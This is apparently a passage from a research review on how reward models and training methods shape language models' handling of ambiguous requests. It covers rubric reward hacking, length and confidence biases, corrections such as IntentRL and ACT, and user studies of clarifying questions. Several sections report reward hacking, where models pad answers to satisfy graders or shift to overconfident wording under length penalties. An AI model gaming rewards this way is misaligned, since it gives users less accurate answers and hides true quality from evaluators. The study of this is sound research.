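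The side effects are larger when a developer trains a model to satisfy rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. Strong judges that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges that saw no rubric preferred the original on 78.4% (figures from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric weight went to items that reward the presence of something, so the rubric did little to penalize excess.

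The graders also made mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader during training on medical questions, the share of newly credited rubric items that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Across all runs, in about a third of such errors, the response contained only one part of a two-part item. Such a grader could credit a response for "adult and child doses" when it gives only the adult dose, so a high rubric score doesn't guarantee that the response covers both readings.

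Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a measure of precision to the reward:

1. A model splits the response into units of about one sentence.
2. A grader matches the units to rubric items. Each item has one credit, which it divides equally among the units that address it.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the response.
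4. The grader also checks whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.
5. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the weighted share of rubric items that the response satisfies.

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. With equal weights, a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 give 0.45, while a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.7 give 0.75. Training on the new reward made responses 2.6 times shorter than training on recall alone, with similar recall. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical test set and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

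This is good evidence that a developer can cut length without losing coverage, as long as coverage also raises the reward. But the method depends on which readings the rubric's author thought of. A sentence about the women's team counts as necessary if the rubric has an item for it, but lowers precision if the author thought only of the men's team.

Rubric training doesn't always lengthen responses. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on rubrics averaged 364 tokens per answer, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for one trained on rubrics written by people. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a stock phrase or layout that satisfies one item isn't rewarded every time.

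### Confident wording

Reward models also prefer answers that sound sure. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and measured how often they still scored higher than incorrect ones. Averaged over four sets of questions, accuracy fell by 9 points for DeBERTa and by 23 to 31 points for the newer reward models.

The reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, even where it was appropriate. When two answers are both wrong, a good reward model should prefer the one that expresses uncertainty. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B did so less than 1% of the time. It also preferred the direct wording of a correct answer nearly as strongly on questions it got wrong as on those it got right, so it wasn't using its own knowledge to judge when uncertainty was justified.

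This works against a hedged answer that contains words like "I'm not sure". It may not hurt an enumeration, which can state each answer without hedging. "Assuming you mean the men's team" is an intermediate case because it expresses doubt about what the user meant but not about the number of titles. A reward model may not make that distinction, and the test didn't include such phrases.

A vague answer can also sound confident. The broad responses in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues scored well even though they contained little specific information. A model trained on these scores could learn to avoid "I'm not sure" and still not give the user a number.

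### What corrections do to coverage

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used

$$R' = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{n}{100}$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of tokens in the response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained a small Llama model with λ at 0, 4 and 8, running each setting four times:

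| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused the shift. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change with the penalty.

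Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction reduces the reward for one shortcut and training shifts the model to another. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which had already heavily penalized expressions of doubt in the earlier tests. Once every word lowers the score, those expressions are obvious ones to cut. The model might also stop answering a second reading of the request, but coverage wasn't among the main outcomes they measured.

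A rough calculation shows how that could happen. In the 40/35/25 example from the section on human ratings, the enumeration beats the best committed answer 60 to 40, a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in the reward model's score. The enumeration has 30 more words, perhaps 40 tokens, so a λ of 4 subtracts 1.6 and puts the committed answer ahead. If each word lowers an answer's value to users by 0.7 points, the enumeration has an expected value of 75.5 and the committed answer 36.5, so the penalty reverses a correct choice. Any λ above about 1 would reverse it.

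The rule for adding a reading already subtracts a penalty, λ, for every word, so the formula isn't at fault. The difficulty is setting λ to match the burden that extra words place on users. This is harder because reward models score on different scales. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses ranged from about 3 to 20 points among the four newer models that Fein and colleagues tested. The same λ could therefore be severe with one model and barely noticeable with another.

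Another approach estimates the effect of length from the scores and removes it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that does this with a fitted curve. Across all requests, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter responses to the same request higher. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length effect. A developer who checked only the overall correlation would think the problem was solved, but a response that answers every reading would now be at a disadvantage against a short answer.

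Benchmarks that compare chat models often report a length-controlled win rate. As *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes for one benchmark, the calculation adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b + \gamma d)}}$$

Here *θ<sub>a</sub>* and *θ<sub>b</sub>* are the strengths of the two chat models, *d* is the relative difference in length between their responses, and *γ* is the effect of length on the judge. Setting *d* to zero gives an estimate of which model would win at equal length. However, *γ* is an average over many requests, so the adjustment treats 15 words that answer a second reading the same as any other 15 words. If longer responses win partly because they contain more useful answers, the adjustment also removes some of the credit for those answers.

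Hu and colleagues instead compare each response with a reference response of similar length. An answer covering two readings would then be judged against one of about the same length that covers a single reading in more detail, which is a fairer test of whether the second reading was worth including.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct these biases in the reward model itself. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given bias, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward model to prefer the other one. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the model chose the vague response about 30 percentage points less often, and its disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. Its scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The method slightly increased disagreement with people about lists, where the model's original preference had already matched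 theirs.

For ambiguous requests, the broad response should win in some training pairs and lose in others. If it always loses, the reward model may learn to penalize coverage of any kind. In some pairs, the preferred response could address a second valid reading, while the rejected one spends the same length on extra detail about the first. In others, the extra detail could be preferred over an irrelevant second reading. Training on both kinds could teach the model to distinguish useful coverage from padding.

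Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity instead. They average its activations separately over verbose and concise correct solutions, take the difference as a "length direction", and remove that component before the model computes a score. This raised accuracy on verbose correct solutions for all four newer models, by as much as 19 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and hardly changed accuracy on concise ones. Because they built the direction from padded maths solutions, removing it may not lower the reward for a useful second answer, but they didn't test that.

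A fixed set of responses is not a safe test of any of these corrections. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can give identical results on it, because training leads the chat model to write responses that aren't in the set. They recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward and then measuring other properties, at least length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported results to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another. For ambiguous requests, coverage would also need to be measured.

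### The missing test on ambiguous requests

The closest direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences. They had a model judge score responses to underspecified requests out of 10. Responses that gave several possible answers averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In a separate benchmark, they found six underspecified requests where one model had asked for clarification, and that response lost in five.

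This suggests that model judges rate responses that list several answers above clarifying questions. It doesn't show whether they also rate them above committed answers, because the comparison didn't include any. The comparison also didn't control for length, and the responses with several answers were probably longer.

No published test seems to hold length fixed on ambiguous requests while varying the number of readings answered, so the link between these biases and enumeration is an inference. The evidence suggests that reward models score a plainly worded, labelled enumeration above a hedged answer or a clarifying question. It is much less clear whether they score it above a short committed answer, since newer reward models penalise padding and may or may not treat a second reading as padding.

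A suitable experiment could give reward models four responses of 17 words each. All of them begin "Louisville's men's team has won two national titles, in 1980 and 1986" and differ only in the last five words:

| Ending | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "both under coach Denny Crum" | Detail on the same reading |
| "which makes two in total" | Repetition |
| "the women's team has none" | A second plausible reading |
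| "the football team has none" | An answer that the question, which says "basketball", rules out |

If the scorer rates the women's-team ending above the coach ending when length is fixed, that would show that it rewards answering the second reading. Rating the football ending above the coach ending would show coverage bias, because no user could have meant the football team. Separate versions could present the same two answers as a list or add "I'm not sure which team you mean", to measure the effects of formatting and expressed doubt.

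The experiment would need a few hundred questions, including some that nearly everyone would read the same way. A good reward model would give less credit for answering the second reading on those questions than on the others, while a biased one would give the same credit every time. AmbigQA could supply questions and answers but not the probability of each reading, so the researchers would first have to ask a sample of people what they took each question to mean. The same people could rate the responses according to their own reading, which would show how much credit the second reading deserves.

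## Training experiments: rewards that pay for one answer or for several

Tests of reward models show which responses get higher scores, but not what a chat model learns from those scores. Several groups have trained small models without a reward model, using a program to compute rewards from lists of valid answers. Because the designers know exactly what earns a reward, these experiments give the clearest evidence of which reward leads to which strategy.

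### Why a reward for one answer teaches commitment

In the simplest design, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the Louisville question comes up many times in training, with "Two" as the reference 70% of the time and "None" the other 30%. If the model answers "Two" with probability *m*, its expected reward is

$$0.7m + 0.3(1 - m) = 0.3 + 0.4m$$

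The expected reward is highest when *m* is 1, so training pushes the model towards answering "Two" every time. Answering in proportion to the references, with *m* at 0.7, would give an expected reward of only 0.58. Even if the references were split 51/49, always giving the more common answer would maximise the reward. Listing both answers doesn't help if the program requires an exact match, because "Men's team: two. Women's team: none" matches neither reference.

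The habit is also hard to undo. Common training algorithms sample a group of responses to a question and make those that score above the group's average more likely. Once every sampled response is "Two", training has no other answer to reinforce.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, measured this narrowing on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give a single diagnosis and another to give three. Thirty responses from the first version contained about four different diagnoses on average. Ten responses from the second, also thirty diagnoses in total, contained about eight.

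The narrowing can start earlier, when a model learns by imitating written responses. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually pair each request with one response, or keep only the highest-scoring of several, so other valid responses may never appear in the data. They recommend keeping several per request when responses are varied and easy to generate. But if each response answers a single reading, the model learns to vary its guess between conversations, and each user still gets only one reading. To learn enumeration, a model needs examples of responses that cover several readings, or rewards for producing them.

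### IntentRL: paying for recall

Saparina and Lapata designed a training method, IntentRL, that rewards this directly. It produces labelled lists like the one about Silesia:

1. The model reasons about what the question could mean and writes up to five pairs, each made up of a reading and its answer.
2. A program compares each answer with each reference answer. Two database queries get a similarity of 1 if they return the same results and 0 otherwise. For conversational questions, the similarity is the word overlap.
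3. The program pairs answers with references one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity. A repeated answer therefore can't count twice.
4. If the question has several reference answers, the reward is the total similarity divided by the number of references (recall). If it has only one, the reward is the total divided by the number of answers in the response (precision).
5. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

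The data needs only lists of valid answers. Nobody has to write out the readings or any clarifying questions.

Recall never penalises an extra answer. The table shows the rewards for a question with two possible answers, A and B. It includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for comparison:

| Answers in the response | Recall, if A and B are valid | F1, if A and B are valid | Precision, if only A is valid |
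|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B and one wrong answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| A, B and three wrong answers | 1 | 0.57 | 0.2 |

When a model has identified a question as ambiguous but may not have found both answers, its best strategy under a recall reward is to give all five allowed answers. Only the five-answer cap and the precision reward on unambiguous questions discourage this. An F1 reward would also discourage it on ambiguous questions, because giving five answers would then earn less than giving one. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this type of reward, after an automated search for valid answers missing from the original data.

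The model also has to judge which reward will apply, since nothing in the question marks it as ambiguous. Suppose the model can answer both readings, and let *q* be the probability that the question has two valid answers. The average reward is 1 − *q*/2 for giving one answer and (1 + *q*)/2 for giving two, so two are better when *q* is above one half. In the original training data, only 11% of the Abg-CoQA questions and 30% of the Ambrosia questions were ambiguous. A model that couldn't tell which questions were ambiguous would therefore get the highest average reward by giving one answer every time.

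Saparina and Lapata changed this by repeating the ambiguous examples until they made up 75% of the data. The same model would now get the highest expected reward by enumerating every time. Adding a third answer would now also raise the expected reward if, on an ambiguous question, it had more than about an 11% chance of being a valid answer that the first two missed.

They trained Qwen3 4B on each dataset separately. Full coverage in the table is the share of ambiguous questions for which the response contains every valid answer. A model judge checked the conversational answers, and a program ran the database queries. For the large prompted model, the table shows the version with the higher coverage on each dataset.

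| Model | Abg-CoQA: full coverage | Abg-CoQA: precision on unambiguous questions | Ambrosia: full coverage | Ambrosia: precision on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list readings | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, same prompt | 50.4% | 47.2% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate correct lists | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL | **61.0%** | 40.7% | **74.1%** | 74.7% |
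| IntentRL without repeated ambiguous examples | 15.5% | **82.1%** | 9.2% | **81.7%** |

IntentRL had the highest coverage on both datasets, but on unambiguous conversational questions its precision was only 40.7% and its recall was 90.9%, which implies roughly two answers to a question that had one. The prompted model was equally imprecise, so training neither caused nor fixed the problem. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra plausible readings are better than a silent wrong guess where safety matters. Some of the extra answers may also address real readings, since Abg-CoQA's annotators agreed poorly on what was ambiguous. But many probably just give users with clear questions more text to read.

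The last row of the table is the most informative about cause because only the share of ambiguous examples differed, while the model and the reward formula stayed the same. Full coverage fell from 61.0% to 15.5% on one dataset and from 74.1% to 9.2% on the other. Saparina and Lapata attribute the drop to the training algorithm, which learns more readily from easy, unambiguous examples. The threshold of one half suggests a second reason. When most questions have one answer, a model that recognises ambiguity poorly does well to commit to one answer.

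Much larger models did worse than IntentRL on Ambrosia when given the same prompt. GPT-5.4 reached 16.0% full coverage at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 14.5%. But IntentRL had trained on questions from the same dataset. On AmbiQT, a set of database questions it hadn't trained on, its full coverage was 49.1%, compared with 38.2% for the prompted 235B model. The model trained by imitation reached only 9.1% there, so training with the reward generalized better than imitation did.

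Missing knowledge limits the method too. On AmbigQA, without any documents to consult, IntentRL raised F1 from 6.3 to just 13.6.

### Other formats for the same skill

An enumeration is only one use for a list of readings. Saparina and Lapata also tested answers without labels, repeated sampling, and clarifying questions, again measuring full coverage:

| Approach | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
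| IntentRL, readings with answers | 61.0% | **74.1%** |
| IntentRL, answers only | **61.8%** | 71.8% |
| Original Qwen3 4B, ten separate answers | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Original Qwen3 4B, clarifying question | 41.5% | 6.1% |
| IntentRL, clarifying question | 55.3% | 63.4% |

Leaving out the labels hardly changed coverage, so the improvement comes from finding the readings rather than from the format. The labels are still useful to a reader. In a sample of 172 pairs, annotators judged that the stated reading fitted its answer about 90% of the time, although the reward did not depend on this.

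When the original model answered each ambiguous Ambrosia question ten separate times, the ten answers together never included every valid query. The model also didn't ask for clarification or mention the ambiguity when the prompt didn't suggest it. Richter and Papadakis similarly found that a model writing code often chose the same reading in every sample.

To test clarifying questions, the researchers had the model list the readings and then write a question. A much larger Qwen model generated every reply a user might give, and either the original model or IntentRL answered each one. The researchers pooled those answers to measure coverage. The best version came fairly close to direct enumeration, and most of its advantage over the original model came from having IntentRL list the readings. When the original model skipped the list, its coverage was 36.6% on Abg-CoQA and 8.4% on Ambrosia,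 so its own list improved coverage on one dataset and slightly lowered it on the other. An accurate list of readings is therefore useful for asking clarifying questions as well as for enumerating answers.

This comparison puts asking at a disadvantage. Saparina and Lapata hadn't trained any model to write the questions or use the replies, and coverage fell whenever the simulated user overlooked a possible reply. A real user needs to give only one reply and then reads only one answer. Full coverage doesn't account for the benefit of that shorter answer or the inconvenience of the extra turn.

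### Multi-Answer RL: always giving a set

Puri and colleagues' method, Multi-Answer RL, asks for exactly *K* different answers and counts how many are valid. If *A* is the set of answers and *Y*\* the set of valid ones, the reward is

$$R(A, Y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if it isn't. A response that repeats an answer gets a reward of zero. Wrong answers aren't penalized, much as with recall, but the number of answers is fixed, so the model can't give more or fewer. The reward therefore trains a model to choose which answers to include, but not to recognize when a request needs only one.

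A second version also asks for a confidence *q<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = R(A, Y^*) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the first two of three diagnoses are valid. Confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 lead to a deduction of about 0.10 and a reward of 1.90. Claiming complete confidence in all three leads to a deduction of 0.33. If an answer is valid with probability *p*, the expected deduction is smallest when the stated confidence is also *p*, and exaggerating the confidence increases it.

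Puri and colleagues tested sets of three on medical diagnosis, on trivia questions with some or all of the relevant passages removed, and on short Python tasks. In the table, they drew three separate responses from the model trained to give one answer, and also prompted that same model to give three answers at once. These are the results without the confidence term:

| Task | Training and prompt | Coverage score | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
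|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Trained on one, sampled three times | 0.62 | **0.50** | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Trained on one, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Trained on three | **0.79** | 0.42 | **677** |
| Trivia | Trained on one, sampled three times | 0.17 | **0.19** | 1,466 |
| Trivia | Trained on one, asked for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| Trivia | Trained on three | **0.27** | **0.19** | **544** |
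| Code | Trained on one, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Code | Trained on one, asked for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| Code | Trained on three | **1.35** | **0.49** | **235** |

The coverage score reflects how many of the three answers were correct, not the share of all valid answers that the response found. The paper describes it as both a number and a share, but the code scores above 1 must be counts. The scores are therefore best used to compare methods on the same task.

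For diagnosis, training on sets raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79, while the accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The drop is serious if patients or doctors act on the first suggestion, but the request for several answers may have caused it, rather than the reward. The first-answer accuracy of the model trained on one answer also fell to 0.42 when it was asked for three. Results with the confidence term are consistent with this explanation. First-answer accuracy was 0.55 for the model trained to give one answer, 0.32 when that model had to give three, and 0.43 after training on sets.

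First-answer accuracy on code rose from 0.29 to 0.49, so generating several solutions needn't make the first one worse. But these tasks were well specified, and the three answers were different programs for the same task, so the result isn't evidence about covering several readings.

The confidence term could be useful for ambiguous requests, because the rule for adding a reading depends on a probability. In diagnosis, it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.01 for the first answer. It worked less well on trivia, where the gap was still 0.31. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

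These confidences also measure whether an answer is valid, not whether the user wanted it. "Two" and "None" are both valid for Louisville, so a well-trained model could give each a confidence near 1. To learn that 70% of users mean the men's team, it would need training examples that record what users meant.

### A policy that adapts to the price of words and questions

The methods so far reward coverage without charging for the reader's time. Berant and colleagues trained on their cost-penalised reward instead, with the two penalties written into the prompt. They used self-play, in which one copy of Gemma 2 9B acted as the assistant and another as the user:

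1. A program chooses a question and one of its readings. The simulated user knows the reading but sends only the ambiguous question.
2. The assistant answers, enumerates or asks one clarifying question. If it asks, the user replies without revealing the full reading, and the assistant then answers or enumerates.
3. The user extracts a final answer from the response, and the program calculates the reward.
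4. The program repeats this 192 times per question with different penalties. It discards conversations with very low accuracy, as well as those where the user ignored what the assistant wrote.
5. For each question and pair of penalties, it averages the reward for each sequence of actions, such as "ask, then answer", over all the readings and picks the best sequence.
6. The assistant trains on the best conversation for each reading that followed this sequence. The whole process runs three times.

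The averaging in step 5 keeps lucky guesses out of the training data. With a penalty of 0.7 points a word, answering "Two, in 1980 and 1986" scores 96.5 if the user meant the men's team. The 20-word enumeration scores only 86, so keeping the single best conversation would teach the model to guess. Averaged over both readings, which Berant and colleagues treat as equally likely, the guess scores 46.5.

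After one round of training, the version with averaging had a higher reward on AmbigQA than a version without it (2.0 versus −11.5). The version without averaging was slightly more accurate, so its lower reward must have come from extra words and questions rather than wrong guesses. On the financial questions in PACIFIC, the two versions' rewards differed by only about one point.

The next table shows the results for ambiguous questions after all three rounds, averaged over nine combinations of penalties:

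| Policy | AmbigQA: reward | AmbigQA: accuracy | PACIFIC: reward | PACIFIC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the penalties | −34.5 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 55.3 |
| Always one answer | 1.3 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Always enumerate | −46.5 | 15.7 | −21.4 | 54.6 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 16.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Trained on direct answers only | 3.6 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 57.6 |
| Steerable policy | **6.6** | **19.9** | **54.3** | **65.7** |
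| Best sequence chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 23.1 | 65.2 | 73.9 |

The steerable policy did better than any fixed strategy on both datasets. On AmbigQA, part of the gain came from better answers. Training on direct answers alone raised the reward by 2.3 points over always giving one answer, and the full method added another 3.0. The full method's advantage was much larger on PACIFIC, where the documents supplied the facts. On both datasets, the policy still scored about 10 points below the best choice in hindsight.

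Training also made the model ask questions less often as the penalty for them rose, and enumerate less often as the penalty per word rose. On AmbigQA, it asked a question in 54.8% of conversations with no penalty, 42.7% at a penalty of 2 and 18.3% at a penalty of 20. It enumerated in 28.9% of conversations at a penalty per word of 0.1, 14.6% at 0.7 and 9.5% at 5. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only the prompt, enumerated more than half the time at every penalty. The trained model also behaved sensibly at penalties it hadn't seen in training.

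These averages don't show how poorly the model chose which questions to enumerate. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising the penalty per word from 0.1 to 5 changed whether the best response was an enumeration. The model made the right switch in only 9% of these cases on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. For clarifying questions, with the penalty rising from 0 to 20, it made the right switch in 45% and 62% of cases. Berant and colleagues think the gap arose because Gemma's practice conversations contained better clarifying questions than enumerations. The fixed-policy results fit this explanation, since enumerating every time raised accuracy by only one or two points on either dataset.

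The policy also asked for clarification on 26.5% of unambiguous AmbigQA questions, compared with 40.2% of ambiguous ones. This is partly a result of the reward, because a needless clarifying question doesn't lower it when the penalty for asking is zero.

The starting model also affects how often the trained model asks questions. On PACIFIC, after one round of training, the smaller Gemma 2 2B asked in 35.4% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking. Qwen3 4B, trained with the same reward, asked in 6.3%. It had asked in only 3.4% before training, so it probably produced few successful questions to learn from.

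### ACT: training a model to ask

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify*, used pairs of responses instead of a numerical reward. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), builds on direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. It starts from existing conversations in which the assistant sometimes asks and sometimes answers:

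1. The response in the original conversation is the preferred one. If it asks a clarifying question, another model writes a direct answer as the rejected response. If it answers, the other model writes a question.
2. During training, the model being trained writes its own response. If it answers where the original asked, or asks where the original answered, its response replaces the rejected one.
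3. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
4. If that answer is correct, the whole exchange becomes the preferred response. If it is wrong, the exchange becomes the rejected one.

A clarifying question therefore succeeds only if it fits the original conversation and leads to the right answer. This is close to the approach of Zhang, Knox and Choi, who also judged questions by what followed. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each one added. The table shows results on PACIFIC after training Zephyr 7B, an open model from 2023, on 50 conversations:

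| Training | Choosing whether to ask (F1) | Accuracy after a clarifying question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the original responses | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT with fixed pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated continuations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | **82.2** | **57.2** |

Contrasting the right action with the wrong one matters most for learning when to ask, since the model did worse than plain imitation when the actions were chosen at random. Simulating the rest of the conversation barely affected when the model asked, but it raised accuracy after a question by 7 points. A model can learn when to ask from single turns, but it needs the later turns to learn how to ask well and use the reply.

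Results were weaker on Abg-CoQA. With 250 conversations, ACT raised the similarity between the final and correct answers from 66.2 to 75.1, but it was no better than imitation at choosing when to ask (53.3 versus 53.5). Chen and colleagues suspect the dataset's inconsistent labels are the reason.

Saparina and Lapata report a similarity of 83.0 for IntentRL on the same test and suggest that enumerating can be more effective than asking. The comparison can't settle this because IntentRL used a newer base model and the full training set of 6,468 questions, while ACT used Zephyr and 250 conversations. A fair test would train the same model on the same questions, once to enumerate and once to ask.

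A more recent method rewards questions much as IntentRL rewards answers. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on 537 requests about data tables. When a request is ambiguous, the reward is an F1 score for the model's questions, which falls if questions are irrelevant or repeated and is zero if none are useful. When a request is clear, the reward is 1 for asking nothing and zero for asking anything. If one good question would resolve the ambiguity, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the request is more likely to be ambiguous than clear. As with IntentRL, this threshold of one half is the same whether a wrong guess would be harmless or disastrous.

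### Which reward produced which strategy

Each reward led mostly to the strategy that scored best under it:

| What earned the reward | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | Repeated a few answers across many samples |
| Recall or precision, with 75% ambiguous examples | Enumerated, often on clear conversational questions too |
| Recall or precision, with 11% or 30% ambiguous examples | Seldom covered every reading |
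| Number of valid answers among exactly three | Gave three answers every time |
| Accuracy minus penalties for words and questions | Mixed all the strategies and enumerated or asked less as the penalties rose |
| Asking where the original conversation asked, and reaching the right answer | Asked more accurately and used the replies better |

The evidence for a causal effect is strongest where researchers changed one thing at a time. When only the mix of training examples changed, the same model with the same reward formula switched from covering every reading to mostly committing to one. Given the same prompt, a model trained on sets of answers had higher coverage than one trained on single answers. The contrast between Gemma and Qwen shows that a reward can reinforce a strategy only if the model already tries it sometimes.

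Deployed models often commit to one interpretation without saying so, which fits this pattern. Much of the training in step-by-step reasoning rewards a single correct answer, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that a reasoning-trained model acknowledged ambiguity and other gaps less often than the ordinary version. But none of the training experiments altered the training of a general-purpose assistant. They used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions and database queries with known answers. An assistant also learns from human preferences on essays, advice and code, which could strengthen or cancel the effect of rewarding several answers.

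Every trained model ran with instructions that described its options or warned that a question might be ambiguous. Deployed models behave very differently when a prompt mentions such options, so it isn't clear how much of the training would carry over to an ordinary chat. IntentRL kept its base model's scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but those tests measure correct answers and wouldn't show whether the model had started listing readings of requests like "Suggest a name for my cat".

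None of the methods trained models to state their assumptions as a separate strategy, although IntentRL came close. Its format puts a reading before every answer, even when it gives only one, so a version that usually committed to one reading could still show the user what it had assumed. Saparina and Lapata didn't measure how often a single answer came with a reading more specific than the original question.

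The rewards for coverage also weighted all valid readings equally, because recall gives the same credit for a reading that half of users mean as for one that hardly anyone means. Training with these rewards therefore doesn't teach a model to leave out the women's team when only 5% of users mean it.

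## Studies with users and simulated users: which strategy helps most

The training experiments based their rewards on answer lists and assumed penalties, so they don't show which strategy helps people most. Other researchers have come closer to real use by asking people which response they prefer, counting clicks in a search engine, or having a program play the user. Nobody has compared all the strategies at once. The results depend on how many readings a request has, whether one is much more likely than the others, how long each answer is, how serious a mistake is, and how easily the user can correct it.

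### Number of readings

The most direct comparison is in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*. For each of 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, three annotators chose between seeing answers to every reading and replying to a clarifying question to see only the answer that fitted. Most annotators preferred the clarifying question on 59 of the questions and the full set of answers on 33. The other 8 had no majority.

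All three annotators chose the clarifying question for 23 ambiguous requests and the full set of answers for only 5. The 23 included requests with every number of interpretations, but none of the 5 had more than three. This would make sense if reading effort matters, because each extra interpretation adds a whole answer to the full set but only a short option to a clarifying question. However, five requests are too few to conclude that three interpretations is the limit for preferring the full set.

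The test probably favored the clarifying question. The annotators judged other people's questions, so they weren't waiting for an answer they needed. They were also promised a fitting answer after the clarification, although the researchers' own system scored an F1 of only 40.5 when it answered at that point. The choices didn't include a single best guess, such as "Assuming you mean the men's team: two", so the 59% shows only that annotators preferred a clarifying question to a list of every answer.

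Search engines provide much more data, but it is less direct. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied a Bing feature that shows a clarifying question with two to five clickable options above the results. Across 74.6 million displays, the number of options had little effect on the click rate, which was 5% below average for panels with two options and 3% to 5% above average for panels with three to five.

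Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, looked at human ratings of the same feature. In one dataset, 65% of panels with two options were rated "good", compared with 75% of those with three, 84% with four and 85% with five. In another, panels with three options were rated highest. Panels with two were rated lowest in both, perhaps because two options often leave out what the user wanted. However, panels with two options may appear for different kinds of searches than panels with five, so the number of options may not be the cause of the difference in ratings.

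These results suggest that a clarifying question can offer five readings without putting people off. They provide little evidence about responses that answer every reading, since each reading then needs an answer rather than a word or two. Rahmani and colleagues also asked seven experts what makes a clarifying question useful, and coverage came near the bottom, well behind relevance and natural wording. This fits the poor ratings for questions with two options if people care about finding their own reading rather than seeing all the others.

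Some requests have so many readings that a response covering several can still miss the right one. In *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) collected questions from a Reddit forum, limited to those where the asker had replied to an answer. One person asked, "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" and got an answer about the title "doctor" and medical training, but had wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

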